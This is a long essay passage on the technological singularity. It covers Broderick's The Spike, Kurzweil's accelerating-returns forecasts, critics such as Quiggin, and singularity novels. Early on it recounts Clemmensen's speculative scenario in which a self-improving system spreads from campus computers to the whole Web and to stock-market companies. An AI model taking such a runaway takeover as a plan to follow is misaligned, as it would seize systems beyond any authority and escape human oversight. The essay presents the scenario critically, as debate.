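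This emphasis also made the book easy to criticize. Klemencic (2001), in *The Spike reviewed in Analog*, quotes Tom Easton's objection that atoms are too "sticky" to do what engineers want, so the famous tiny gears and motors do not work very well. Klemencic dismisses this as misinformation. Broderick (2001), in *Re: The Spike reviewed in Analog*, calls it "a very common response, alas" and suggests that people who feel strongly write to the reviewer. Easton's objection applies mainly to shrunken copies of ordinary machines. Living cells are full of working molecular machinery, though they do not produce goods such as washing machines.

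### Routes to a Spike, and ways it might not come

The most direct route is for researchers to write human-level AI programs and run them on very fast machines. Broderick reports an optimistic view that this would take hardware only a hundred or a thousand times better than that of 1995, which fits the dates Vinge had given in 1993. Those who thought that the brain did its processing inside single cells raised the factor to a million. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a millionfold improvement takes about thirty years, only twice as long as a thousandfold improvement.

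Broderick gives more space to a second route, in which the internet combines with its users. He does not expect a telephone network to wake up just because it has enough switches. Clemmensen's version needs one person with the right program. At two in the morning, a student at MIT links a decision-support system to a store of knowledge and a graphical display. He uses the combined system to improve itself, then his operating system, then his hacking program. By about four o'clock he is taking over the campus computers, by six he is running on the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

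Broderick remarks that this looks less like a superintelligent machine than an ordinary person with a powerful tool. Clemmensen answers by treating the student and the machine as a single collaborator, and by defining intelligence very narrowly as the ability to design and build better computer hardware and software. As with Good's machine, the definition does not guarantee a runaway. The scenario assumes that one night's programming would yield enormous gains at every step. The economist Robin Hanson called it "wishful thinking", because computers had been joining the internet for years without a visible takeoff. Other critics pointed to the firewalls that protect individual systems.

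The remaining routes change people directly, through uploading or gradual improvements to the body and brain. In the 1998 exchange between Vinge and his critics, Broderick mentioned rewriting one's own DNA with help from "augmented minds", so he expected progress on one route to help with others.

Broderick also takes seriously several ways the Spike might fail to arrive. Growth could level off, or collapse as an animal population does when it outgrows its landscape. In 1998 he quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, who said "singularity" could mean the inflexion point at which progress starts to slow.

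Human-level AI might also prove impossible on ordinary computers. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued that consciousness, and with it true intelligence, depends on unknown physics that lets living neurons perform calculations no computer can. Vinge replied that if this physics is not mystical, engineers can learn to use it too, and that the important question would still be what people, or the machine itself, could build five months later. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to think the extra research would take decades, as Vinge supposed, rather than centuries.

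A less dramatic possibility is that the future will resemble what official planners expect. Broderick describes a study that the US Air Force released in June 1996, which took a year, consulted some two thousand people over the internet and ran to 3,300 pages. It set out six possible worlds, five of them for 2025 and one for 2015:

- Nationalism and terrorism spread, and coalitions keep shifting.
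- Multinational corporations run a world that only looks benign.
- Technology and wealth grow explosively, but people are isolated and anxious.
- An Asian giant dominates a gloomy and austere West.
- About 15 per cent of people are rich, and the rest have nothing to lose.
- A war in Eurasia is followed by only moderate growth.

The planners had tried hard to think boldly and had consulted science fiction writers and nanotechnology experts. But Broderick complains that none of the six includes a truly discontinuous technology. He treats this as a failure of imagination, although planners might reasonably leave out an event whose consequences nobody could describe.

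Broderick was more cautious about dates than his sources. In 1998 he mentioned 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, as the opinion of "a number of scientists", and ruled out the next decade. Clemmensen had predicted a superintelligence on the internet before May 2006, then decided that it was illogical for anyone to agree with him. Clemmensen reasoned that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for the singularity will come in the last year, so nobody can forecast it ten years ahead. Broderick found the argument persuasive "even if the dating was preposterous".

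The argument is weaker than he thought. With an eighteen-month doubling time, only about 37 per cent of the final level arrives in the last year. More importantly, growth that comes late can still be easy to predict. If water lilies double their area every day and will cover a pond on day thirty, they cover only half of it on day twenty-nine, but anyone who knows the rate can predict the day it will be full. Forecasting is hard when the forecaster doesn't know the rate or how much progress is needed.

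### One S-curve after another

Broderick answers the problem of levelling off with an argument from a talk Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995. According to Broderick, Vinge conceded that exponential growth in any single process must saturate. But Vinge said successful technologies are usually "a superposition of saturating curves", so when one component levels off, another continues the growth.

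A saturating curve of this kind is called an S-curve or sigmoid. It starts slowly, climbs steeply and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose that engineers introduce a new computing technology every ten years, and that each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, starting at 100 units of computing power. Each technology reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling on arrival, 50 per cent ten years later, 99 per cent after twenty years and practically all of it after thirty. Adding up everything in use gives these totals:

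| Year | First technology | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | – | – | 60 |
| 20 | 99 | 500 | 100 | – | 699 |
| 30 | 100 | 990 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 7,090 |

Each of these technologies eventually levels off, but once the series is under way, the total grows roughly tenfold each decade. A fifth technology would bring the total to 71,000 in year 40. This growth can continue only if each successor arrives on time and raises the ceiling by the same multiple. If each ceiling were only 100 units above the last, growth would soon fall behind an exponential.

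When new technologies stop arriving, the total at first shows little sign of it. If nobody invents the fifth technology, the total still rises to 61,000 in year 40, not far below the expected 71,000. By year 50 it is 110,100 instead of about 710,000, and it can never exceed 111,100. Steady growth so far therefore does not show that the next technology is ready.

Vinge's example from the 1995 talk shows why the replacement matters. He said that internet nodes were increasing by 30 per cent a month and that this could continue for a long time. At that rate the number grows about 23-fold in a year and a millionfold in less than four and a half years. Even ten thousand nodes would have become ten billion, more than one for every person then alive. That growth had to slow soon, and overall progress could then have continued only through something other than more nodes.

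Broderick (2012) returned to the subject in *Terrible Angels*, a paper in an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* where writers including Hanson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to fellow philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity. *Terrible Angels* begins with a bleak look at the new century: Ground Zero, Iraq's broken power plants, and the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum. Broderick suggests that this may be only a blip in a curve that is still remaking the future. Much of the rest surveys singularities in fiction, including Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*.

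In the paper, he describes technological time as a series of "upwardly accelerating" S-curves, each taking over as the previous one flattens. This requires faster growth than the example in the table, which is only exponential, so successors have to arrive at ever shorter intervals or bring ever larger jumps. If the gaps started at ten years and kept halving, infinitely many technologies would have to arrive within twenty years. Nobody could keep to that schedule, so the gaps would have to stop shrinking at some point. People could hardly keep to even the first part of it for long, so the argument depends on machines that help design their successors.

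Broderick concludes that nobody could map such a future or know its disasters in advance, and that only "opacity" remains. His S-curves do not fully support this conclusion. A forecaster who knew that new technologies would keep succeeding old ones on time could predict the total of the curves well without knowing anything about the next technology. The forecaster could not predict what people would do with that technology or which accidents would follow, and Broderick's examples, Chernobyl and Fukushima, are such accidents.

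It is also hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will flatten. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that such curves often fit past data impressively but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. This is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but objects to the use of this as a slogan against forecasts of AI progress. Knowing that a curve must eventually flatten is not enough to determine whether it will do so before reaching a given height.

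Broderick knew that earlier enthusiasts for such curves had been wrong. The writer G. Harry Stine, for example, had made wildly optimistic projections. Stine published an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative" in 1961, and another in 1985 saying it still was. When Broderick asked him for his view in 1996, Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative!"

### Abundance, long life and public debate

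Broderick accepts Vinge's central claims but is much more interested in what ordinary people might gain. In the 1998 exchange, he suggested that a Spike could make some of the oldest human conflicts pointless. Nobody would need to steal goods if they could make their own in a "matter-compiler". That might well end a great deal of theft, but people also fight over land, status and power, which no machine could manufacture for everyone.

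Most of his contribution to the exchange defends very long lives against the claim that life would lose its sweetness without death. He has some sympathy with this view, since hunger does improve a meal. But he asks whether freedom requires a class of slaves, or whether people can enjoy health only because others are dying of cancer. He thinks that asking what we would do with endless life is like a slave asking what he would do with freedom, and that the answer is whatever he likes. Some people would waste the extra time, and some might choose to die, a choice he thinks others should respect.

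The comparison is a good reply to the idea that death is good because suffering is good, but a weaker one to the worry that people would run out of things worth doing. Broderick answers that worry with a more practical argument: people who expect less than a century of life, with perhaps a quarter of it spent learning and another quarter in poor health, seldom take up the violin or a new language in middle age. With unlimited healthy years, they would have time for both, and for the mathematics they missed at school. He also thinks following the progress of science would become one of the great entertainments.

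Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent or confine superhuman minds, but Broderick wanted people to try to influence what happened. He called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" rather than reverence. In his view, people may put off discussing the Spike because it seems too frightening or too silly, and so lose the chance to influence it. In *Books : reviews* (2001), a reviewer of the 1997 edition calls his suggested preparations sensible but very unlikely to happen, because politicians would take the subject for science fiction. The reviewer adds that most of the change would come close to the event, so preparing would look less urgent than it was.

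Broderick also voiced a suspicion that Vinge does not dwell on in his essays. He called the Spike "a profoundly suspect suggestion", noted that people had heard similar prophecies from religions, and regretted that the dates came so close to those of the superstitious. He asked whether the hope was no better than a cargo cult, one of the Pacific island movements whose members expected ritual to bring them shiploads of manufactured goods. He replied that science promises to deliver in this world what religions had promised in another. This does not quite answer the question, because cargo cult members also expected delivery in this world. The difference has to be whether the methods work, so the argument again depends on the technologies and the curves.

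### How readers received the book

The book's keenest early readers were the Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technology who discussed such ideas on a mailing list. Broderick belonged to the list and quoted several of them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) thought it was a fine book but wrong, and added that "Wrong, but interesting and informative" was the most anyone could hope for on this subject.

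Some of Yudkowsky's complaints were personal. Broderick had been horrified by his proposal to tinker with the brains of children, and had quoted its dramatic conclusions without the technical reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky also felt that the book made him sound like a socialist, and that Broderick was pretending to be shocked after so long on the list. His most substantial complaint was that Broderick kept trying to describe life after the singularity in human terms. Yudkowsky wrote that we cannot work out what that life would be like and should concentrate on how to get there.

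This identifies a real tension in the book, because Broderick imagines a future that its first subtitle calls unimaginable. But if people followed Yudkowsky's advice and refused to think about where they are going, they could not decide whether they want to get there, and there would be little to discuss in Broderick's public debate.

The Australian press paid less attention. Broderick (1997), in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, told the list that the book had received many good radio interviews but surprisingly few reviews. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising", one of them by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future, and had published sarcastic replies. The *Age*, a major Melbourne newspaper, was more favourable. This is Broderick's own account, so the two hostile critics may have had better points than it suggests.

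American reviewers of the 2001 edition were divided. Publishers Weekly thought the book might bring the debate to a wider audience, but found its vocabulary too technical for many general readers. It also said the rate of scientific change had already "spiked" over the past five hundred years, which obscures Broderick's point that the Spike is still to come. The novelist Norman Spinrad, reviewing the book for *Asimov's*, found it occasionally fascinating, sometimes boring and generally disturbing. In *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, Broderick (2001) reported Spinrad's view that the book was science fictional speculation that seemed to forget it was a kind of science fiction, and that Vinge had become the prophet of "a little cult". Spinrad also wrongly credited Vinge with Broderick's term "the Spike".

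### *Transcension*

Broderick soon put the idea into *Transcension* (2002), a novel named after the strongest of Sandberg's meanings, in which people become something completely different and unknowable. Most of the novel takes place late in the twenty-first century, when humanity has handed control of its destiny to the Aleph, a constantly evolving, godlike AI. According to Kirkus Reviews' *TRANSCENSION*, Abdel-Malik, a judge murdered in 2004 and brought back to life about seventy years later, now rules on human affairs. He punishes Amanda, a violinist and hacker who is nearly thirty but still counts as an adolescent, for trying to hitch a ride on a high-speed underground freight train.

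Amanda escapes her confinement electronically and uses robot bees to get the attention of Mathewmark, a young man from an isolated religious community that bans all technology. He helps her and her boyfriend get into a ventilator shaft, and nearly dies when the plan goes wrong. Doctors rebuild his brain with computer circuitry. His new abilities help him and Amanda discover that the Aleph has planned an apocalyptic event to take everyone to the next stage of evolution.

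The characters represent several of the possibilities in *The Spike*: revival after death, a youth that lasts for decades, an enhanced brain, and a community that refuses all of these. In Vinge's fiction, the Blight is an enemy, and the humans who vanish leave only an empty Earth. The Aleph is closer to a government, and its subjects live with it for years before the decisive change. There has been no public debate of the kind Broderick had called for, and people learn of the change only because two of them go looking. Kirkus Reviews called the book pretentious but often brilliant, and complained of its "windy sermons".

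## How did Ray Kurzweil and other popularisers change the idea?

Broderick drew the singularity as a graph but did not fully trust the graph. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose books brought the idea to a wider public, trusts it enough to predict dates from it. He also thinks people can say a good deal about the world after the singularity and can take part in it, whereas Vinge described the singularity as an opaque wall.

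### From *Mind Children* to Kurzweil

Hans Moravec had already used a similar method in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the computing power of the brain by scaling up from the retina, projected the growth of hardware, and concluded that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. He expected intelligent machines to then improve themselves and surpass humans, though people might join them by moving their minds into robots. Ten years later he changed the date for human-level AI to 2040.

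Moravec's title presents the robots as our descendants. This makes being left behind easier to accept, since parents expect their children to outlive them. But unlike a child, who inherits much of its parents' nature, a machine would inherit only what its builders managed to put into it.

In the 1990s, the Extropians discussed such ideas on their mailing list without agreeing on what the singularity was. According to Yudkowsky (2007), their old list of frequently asked questions defined it as the inflexion point after which progress slows, one of the meanings Sandberg had listed. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument and that nothing in particular follows from it. Kurzweil knew people from this circle, and in the acknowledgements to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) he thanks Moravec, Max More and Broderick for checking the scientific content.

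### The law of accelerating returns

As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil decided that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't get them to work. He began to model technological trends so that he could design products for the parts and markets that would exist when he finished. This is a sensible way to use trends over a few years, but his books apply the same method over decades.

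Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with machines as intelligent as people, and he found it hard to see beyond that point. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) became a best-seller. The press profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) credits the book with reviving the debate about machine intelligence, and mentions its forecast that computers with sophisticated emotions would demand civil rights.

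Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the theory behind his dates. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so it speeds up exponentially. As it becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, and a new one replaces it. Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of it. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation.

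The claim about new methods is Vinge's 1995 answer that one S-curve follows another. Kurzweil added data to it by plotting 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. They span five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

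He gives a simple mathematical model in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

More knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, growth becomes "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil considers formulas that would reach infinity at a definite date but finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. So, like Vinge, he doesn't expect a mathematical singularity.

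The equations don't include engineers or account for discoveries getting harder. They assume that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced. Whether that would hold for machines that improve themselves is a separate question. The model shows how growth could accelerate, but the evidence that it did comes from the 49 machines.

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

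Kurzweil fitted this formula to the data for the twentieth century, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023, the inner fraction is 3.4 and its power is 1.23, which gives about 4.505. Six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03, so $1,000 should buy about 10^16 calculations per second. Other years work the same way:

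| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001, or one every 28 hours |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used 10^16, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Either figure gives a date of around 2023 for a $1,000 computer with the raw power of one brain.

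Kurzweil says that even a large error in his figure for the brain would move the date by only a few years, and on his curve he is right. He estimates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his figure of 10^16, yet the formula reaches that level in 2031. The date is far more sensitive to the growth rate. Computing power has to double about 22 times to get from its level in the year 2000 to 10^16, which takes until 2022 if it doubles every year but until 2044 if it doubles every two years.

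Kurzweil stresses that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. He expects the software to come mainly from scientists copying the brain's design. He thinks the best way to capture every important detail would be to send billions of nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells, through the brain's capillaries. He also suggests that computers could learn to read and then work through all the world's literature. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and therefore human-level machines by 2029. No curve comparable to the one for hardware supports the software forecast. He also expected nanobots to become practical only by 2030, so his preferred method would hardly be ready in time.

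Kurzweil uses a much higher threshold for the singularity itself. Williams's review of the book, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes his prediction that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". Ten billion brains, each performing 10^16 calculations per second, perform 10^26 in total. If $1,000 buys that much computing power, the trillion dollars that Kurzweil says is spent on computing each year buys a billion times as much.

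By the formula, however, $1,000 doesn't buy 10^26 calculations per second until 2049. In 2045 a trillion dollars would buy only about 24 million times the power of all human brains. Four years matter little in a forecast of this kind, but the discrepancy shows where the date comes from. Kurzweil chose a multiple that seemed large enough to transform human life and looked up roughly when the curve, which has no break at 2045, would reach it.

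Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created".

### What merging means

Kurzweil expects the superhuman minds of 2045 to include enhanced humans. Nanobots would repair and rebuild the body and brain cell by cell, and people would gain new abilities by connecting directly to machines. In Williams's example, an Englishman with the right interface could learn French in minutes by downloading it from a Frenchman. People could eventually upload their minds completely. Kurzweil writes that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine.

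Vinge had listed close links between people and computers as one route to superhuman intelligence, but he thought any route would end the human era. Kurzweil insists that "our civilization will remain human". This is hard to interpret, because he also expects the nonbiological part of our intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind by the end of the century. The brain a person was born with would then supply less than one part in 10^24 of the combined intelligence, so keeping it connected would make almost no difference to what that intelligence thought or wanted.

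Kurzweil's better argument is that the nonbiological part will have human qualities because it will derive from the design of the brain. That depends on engineers copying the brain. If they reached the same level another way, the machines might be much less like us.

Kurzweil also has to account for people who prefer to remain unenhanced. In his 2001 essay he predicts that progress will "literally get out of our control", yet he thinks superhuman minds will look to these people like "transcendent servants", who can satisfy every human wish with a trivial part of their power. Even if serving people were that easy, the superhuman minds would still need a reason to do it.

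### Three schools

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. For Vinge, rapid change was only a side effect. Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste", and separated them into three schools. Each has a core claim and a stronger version:

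| School | Core claim | Strong claim | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equal mind could know what they would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
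| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can design still more intelligent ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI claims to know what Vinge said nobody could know. That person also assumes that minds far faster than ours would improve computers at the same pace as human engineers.

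Yudkowsky's schools classify arguments better than they classify people. Vinge used the hardware trend to set his date and Good's runaway to explain the speed of the change, and he concluded that the result would be unpredictable. By 1998 he was defending only something like the core claim of his school. Yudkowsky doesn't place Broderick, who fits best under accelerating change because he named the event after a curve. But Broderick uses Good's argument to explain why the curve steepens, and the "opacity" at its end is Vinge's idea.

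Kurzweil avoids the first conflict by rejecting the strong event horizon claim. He argues that our powers of abstraction are good enough for "meaningful statements" about life after the singularity. The second conflict is harder for him to avoid because he also believes in something like Good's explosion. In the 2001 essay he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would produce a century of progress in an hour, nearly a million times the current rate. He says elsewhere in the essay that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so reaching that speed would take about two hundred years. He adds that the doubling itself is speeding up, which would shorten that time, but a curve fitted to the work of human engineers cannot show by how much once other minds take over.

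Writers still mix the schools. In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the singularity in most of Vinge's stories is the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. That fits the birth of the Blight, but in *Marooned in Realtime* the reader never learns what happened.

### Objections to the curves

Besides the 49 machines, Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, and the Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

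Critics object that Kurzweil picked the milestones. He replies that the line does not depend on his choice, and plots fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events on such lists into 28 clusters, which show the same acceleration.

Using several lists deals with the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to suit himself, but not with a bias that all the lists may share, because people everywhere know the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely. Some of the chart's slope also comes from the way it is constructed. The next event on the list may come hundreds of millions of years after an event of a billion years ago, but it can come at most fifty years after an event of fifty years ago. The gaps therefore have to shrink towards the present whichever events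 the author picks. Modis himself disputes that a singularity is plausible.

The computing curve is much stronger evidence, since it uses the speeds and prices of real machines. In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) repeats the usual objection that no exponential trend lasts for ever. Tyler Emerson, a reader of Quiggin's blog, answered with figures from the book. A one-kilogram rock could in principle perform about 10^42 calculations per second if its particles were suitably organised, and known physics would allow a one-kilogram computer about 10^50. Limits this distant need not stop the trend this century, but they show only that there is room to improve. Emerson thought that such trends were more useful as qualitative than quantitative guides.

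Quiggin was willing to take the computing curve seriously, but he doubted that the rest of life was following it. His copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. The average American spent more time in a car than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly. Advocates of the singularity, he wrote, tend to dismiss such examples because people who can transmit their minds at light speed will not need faster cars. That reply assumes the singularity will happen, which the curves are supposed to show.

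In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer makes a similar case using the death rate of American infants. About 100 in every 1,000 died before their first birthday in 1900, 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. The rate is now too close to zero to fall by large amounts, but its decline has also slowed in proportional terms, which is how Kurzweil measures computing. Between 1900 and 1970 the rate halved every thirty years on average, while over the last thirty years it has fallen by only about a quarter.

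Kurzweil's economic forecasts depend on cheap computing producing general wealth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his forecast that the debts which worried economists in 2005 would "seem like a molehill by 2040". Quiggin's main argument, which he sketched in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) a week before the review, is about this link between computing and wealth. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Computers might then do mostly what they do already, almost free of charge, in which case their contribution to economic growth would dwindle to nothing. Or they might take over more and more of what people produce. He says that when communications became digital around 1990, their rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent. A few years of growth at that rate across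 the economy would make most economic forecasts useless, even without a singularity.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price halves. If people buy exactly twice as much, their spending stays the same and the elasticity is one. If they buy three times as much, spending on computing rises by half, and if they buy one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. As prices keep falling, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Quiggin calls this result a knife-edge because ordinary growth of about 3 per cent can continue only if the elasticity is very close to one.

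He offered one reason why the economy might stay on it. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper machines bring only steady improvement. In 2005 he put the elasticity a little above one. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

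Quiggin reposted the review twice in late 2026. In October, he wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the recent claims about AI and growth. The post's subtitle put superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". In November, he applied the argument to technology companies' spending on data centres in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He argued that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, society will still benefit, but investors will lose most of their money. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but said that nobody could be sure.

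The elasticity argument shows only that the price of computing isn't enough to tell us whether Kurzweil is right, because the same price curve is compatible with both a boom and stagnation. Past elasticity is also an unreliable guide, since it measures demand for machines that did only part of a person's work. Employers would presumably want far more computing if it could replace a whole researcher or driver, but Kurzweil's hardware curve doesn't predict when it could.

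## What happens to people in other writers' singularity stories?

Kurzweil expects people to take part in the singularity by merging with their machines, but novelists have imagined several other fates. By 2005 Jack Dann and Gardner Dozois were able to fill an anthology, *Beyond Singularity*, with stories on the theme, mostly from the previous few years. Broderick noted in *Terrible Angels* that for Vinge, Charles Stross and other pioneers, the singularity usually begins with artificial intelligence. Marc Stiegler, Greg Bear and Ted Chiang begin with changes to the human body instead.

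### Willing change and absorption

Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989, is the most hopeful of these stories. A man who works with computers tells a woman who works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier that a singularity is coming. Summarizing the opening in *The Gentle Seduction*, JumpCrisscross contrasts his cleverness with her feeling of being merely normal. She wants no part of this future, least of all a computer in her head. They separate, and she grows old. When her body starts to fail, she accepts microscopic machines to repair it. Later she accepts a device that connects her to computers, and then further improvements, each seeming reasonable at the time. By the end, her mind is far greater than any human's.

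Stiegler's heroine changes over more than a normal lifetime and makes each decision herself. Stiegler can show her greater mind from inside because readers have known her since she was an ordinary woman, much as they can follow Pollack in "True Names" after his mind expands.

Baen's *The Gentle Seduction*, the publisher's page for Stiegler's collection of that name, describes technology in his work as a "gentle seducer". The word suggests a problem with the consent of the young woman near the mountain. She would have refused the final result, but she only has to agree to one step at a time, and each step changes her a little before the next. This may be no worse than growing up, since adults often become people their younger selves would not have chosen to be. But her consent means something only if she could have stopped at any point without losing her livelihood or her friends, and Stiegler's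 world is benign enough that she never has to find out whether she could.

In Bear's *Blood Music*, almost nobody gets the chance to refuse. Bear published a short version in *Analog* in 1983 and the novel in 1985. Vergil Ulam shares a surname with the mathematician who recorded von Neumann's remark. He works for a biotechnology company and turns some of his own white blood cells into tiny computers. When his employers order him to destroy the cells, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. They multiply, share what they learn and become intelligent as a group. At first they improve his health, and he no longer needs glasses, but then they discover that there is a world outside his body.

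In the short version, a doctor friend kills Vergil to stop the cells from spreading, but has already caught them. In the novel, they spread across North America and dissolve nearly everyone into a single living mass. Vinge cited Bear in 1993 for a picture of major changes within hours, although Vergil carries the cells for much longer than that before they break out.

The cells record the mind of each person they absorb, so these people don't exactly die, and some characters go on thinking inside the mass. Bear shows the greater mind mainly through conversation. Michael Bernard, a scientist who isolates himself in a German laboratory, talks with the cells in his body while they prepare to take him in. The cells use short, simple sentences, as an adult might with a small child, so readers learn what the cells want without having to follow how they think.

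In both Stiegler's and Bear's endings, human memories live on in something much larger. Readers who find Stiegler's ending comforting and Bear's horrible are probably reacting to how people got there.

### Displacement by a better economy

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), named after the musical term for speeding up, follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century. It combines nine stories that Stross published between 2001 and 2004. *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022) summarises the first, in which a "venture altruist" named Manfred Macx gets a call from someone claiming to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. The callers are really the uploaded minds of California spiny lobsters, who want to get away from humans. Manfred finds them work as the crew of a space project.

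Manfred makes his living by giving away ideas and relies on software agents that he runs through his glasses. When a mugger steals the equipment, which also holds many of his memories, he hardly knows who he is. In a May 2026 discussion started by eamag on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader thought that people who delegate their work to AI agents were already becoming similarly dependent on them. Others replied that city dwellers have long been just as helpless without supermarkets and running water.

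The takeoff is soft and lasts for decades. Short news bulletins report the solar system's total thinking power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Each day in the second decade of the century, 45,000 new babies add 10^23 MIPS, and thirty million new microprocessors add the same amount. That implies each brain performs about 2 × 10^24 instructions per second, about two hundred million times Kurzweil's estimate. Each chip would have to perform about 3 × 10^21, roughly 300,000 times what Kurzweil's formula gives for $1,000 in 2023. The figures work well for pacing the story but are no use as a forecast.

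By mid-century, self-aware corporations have overtaken their makers. Machines take apart Mercury, Venus and eventually most of the other planets to build a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells of tiny computers that run on sunlight. A new system, Economics 2.0, allocates resources so much better than markets do that capitalism collapses. Nobody can fully participate in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

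Many of the remaining people end up in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. According to a guide for new arrivals, food, housing, clothes and monster trucks are free, but the arrivals probably have no skills anyone would pay for, and they should never sign a contract with anyone who uses Economics 2.0. Their society is richer than any before it, but a "poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours.

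Their relative poverty matters mainly because the posthumans of the inner solar system, whom people call the Vile Offspring, want raw material for their computers and will soon dismantle the Earth. Manfred's daughter Amber stands for election on a plan to evacuate and loses. Some people escape anyway, because the lobsters offer them passage. The novel shows that free food and housing are not enough to keep people safe unless someone also protects their planet from buyers or thieves who can make better use of it.

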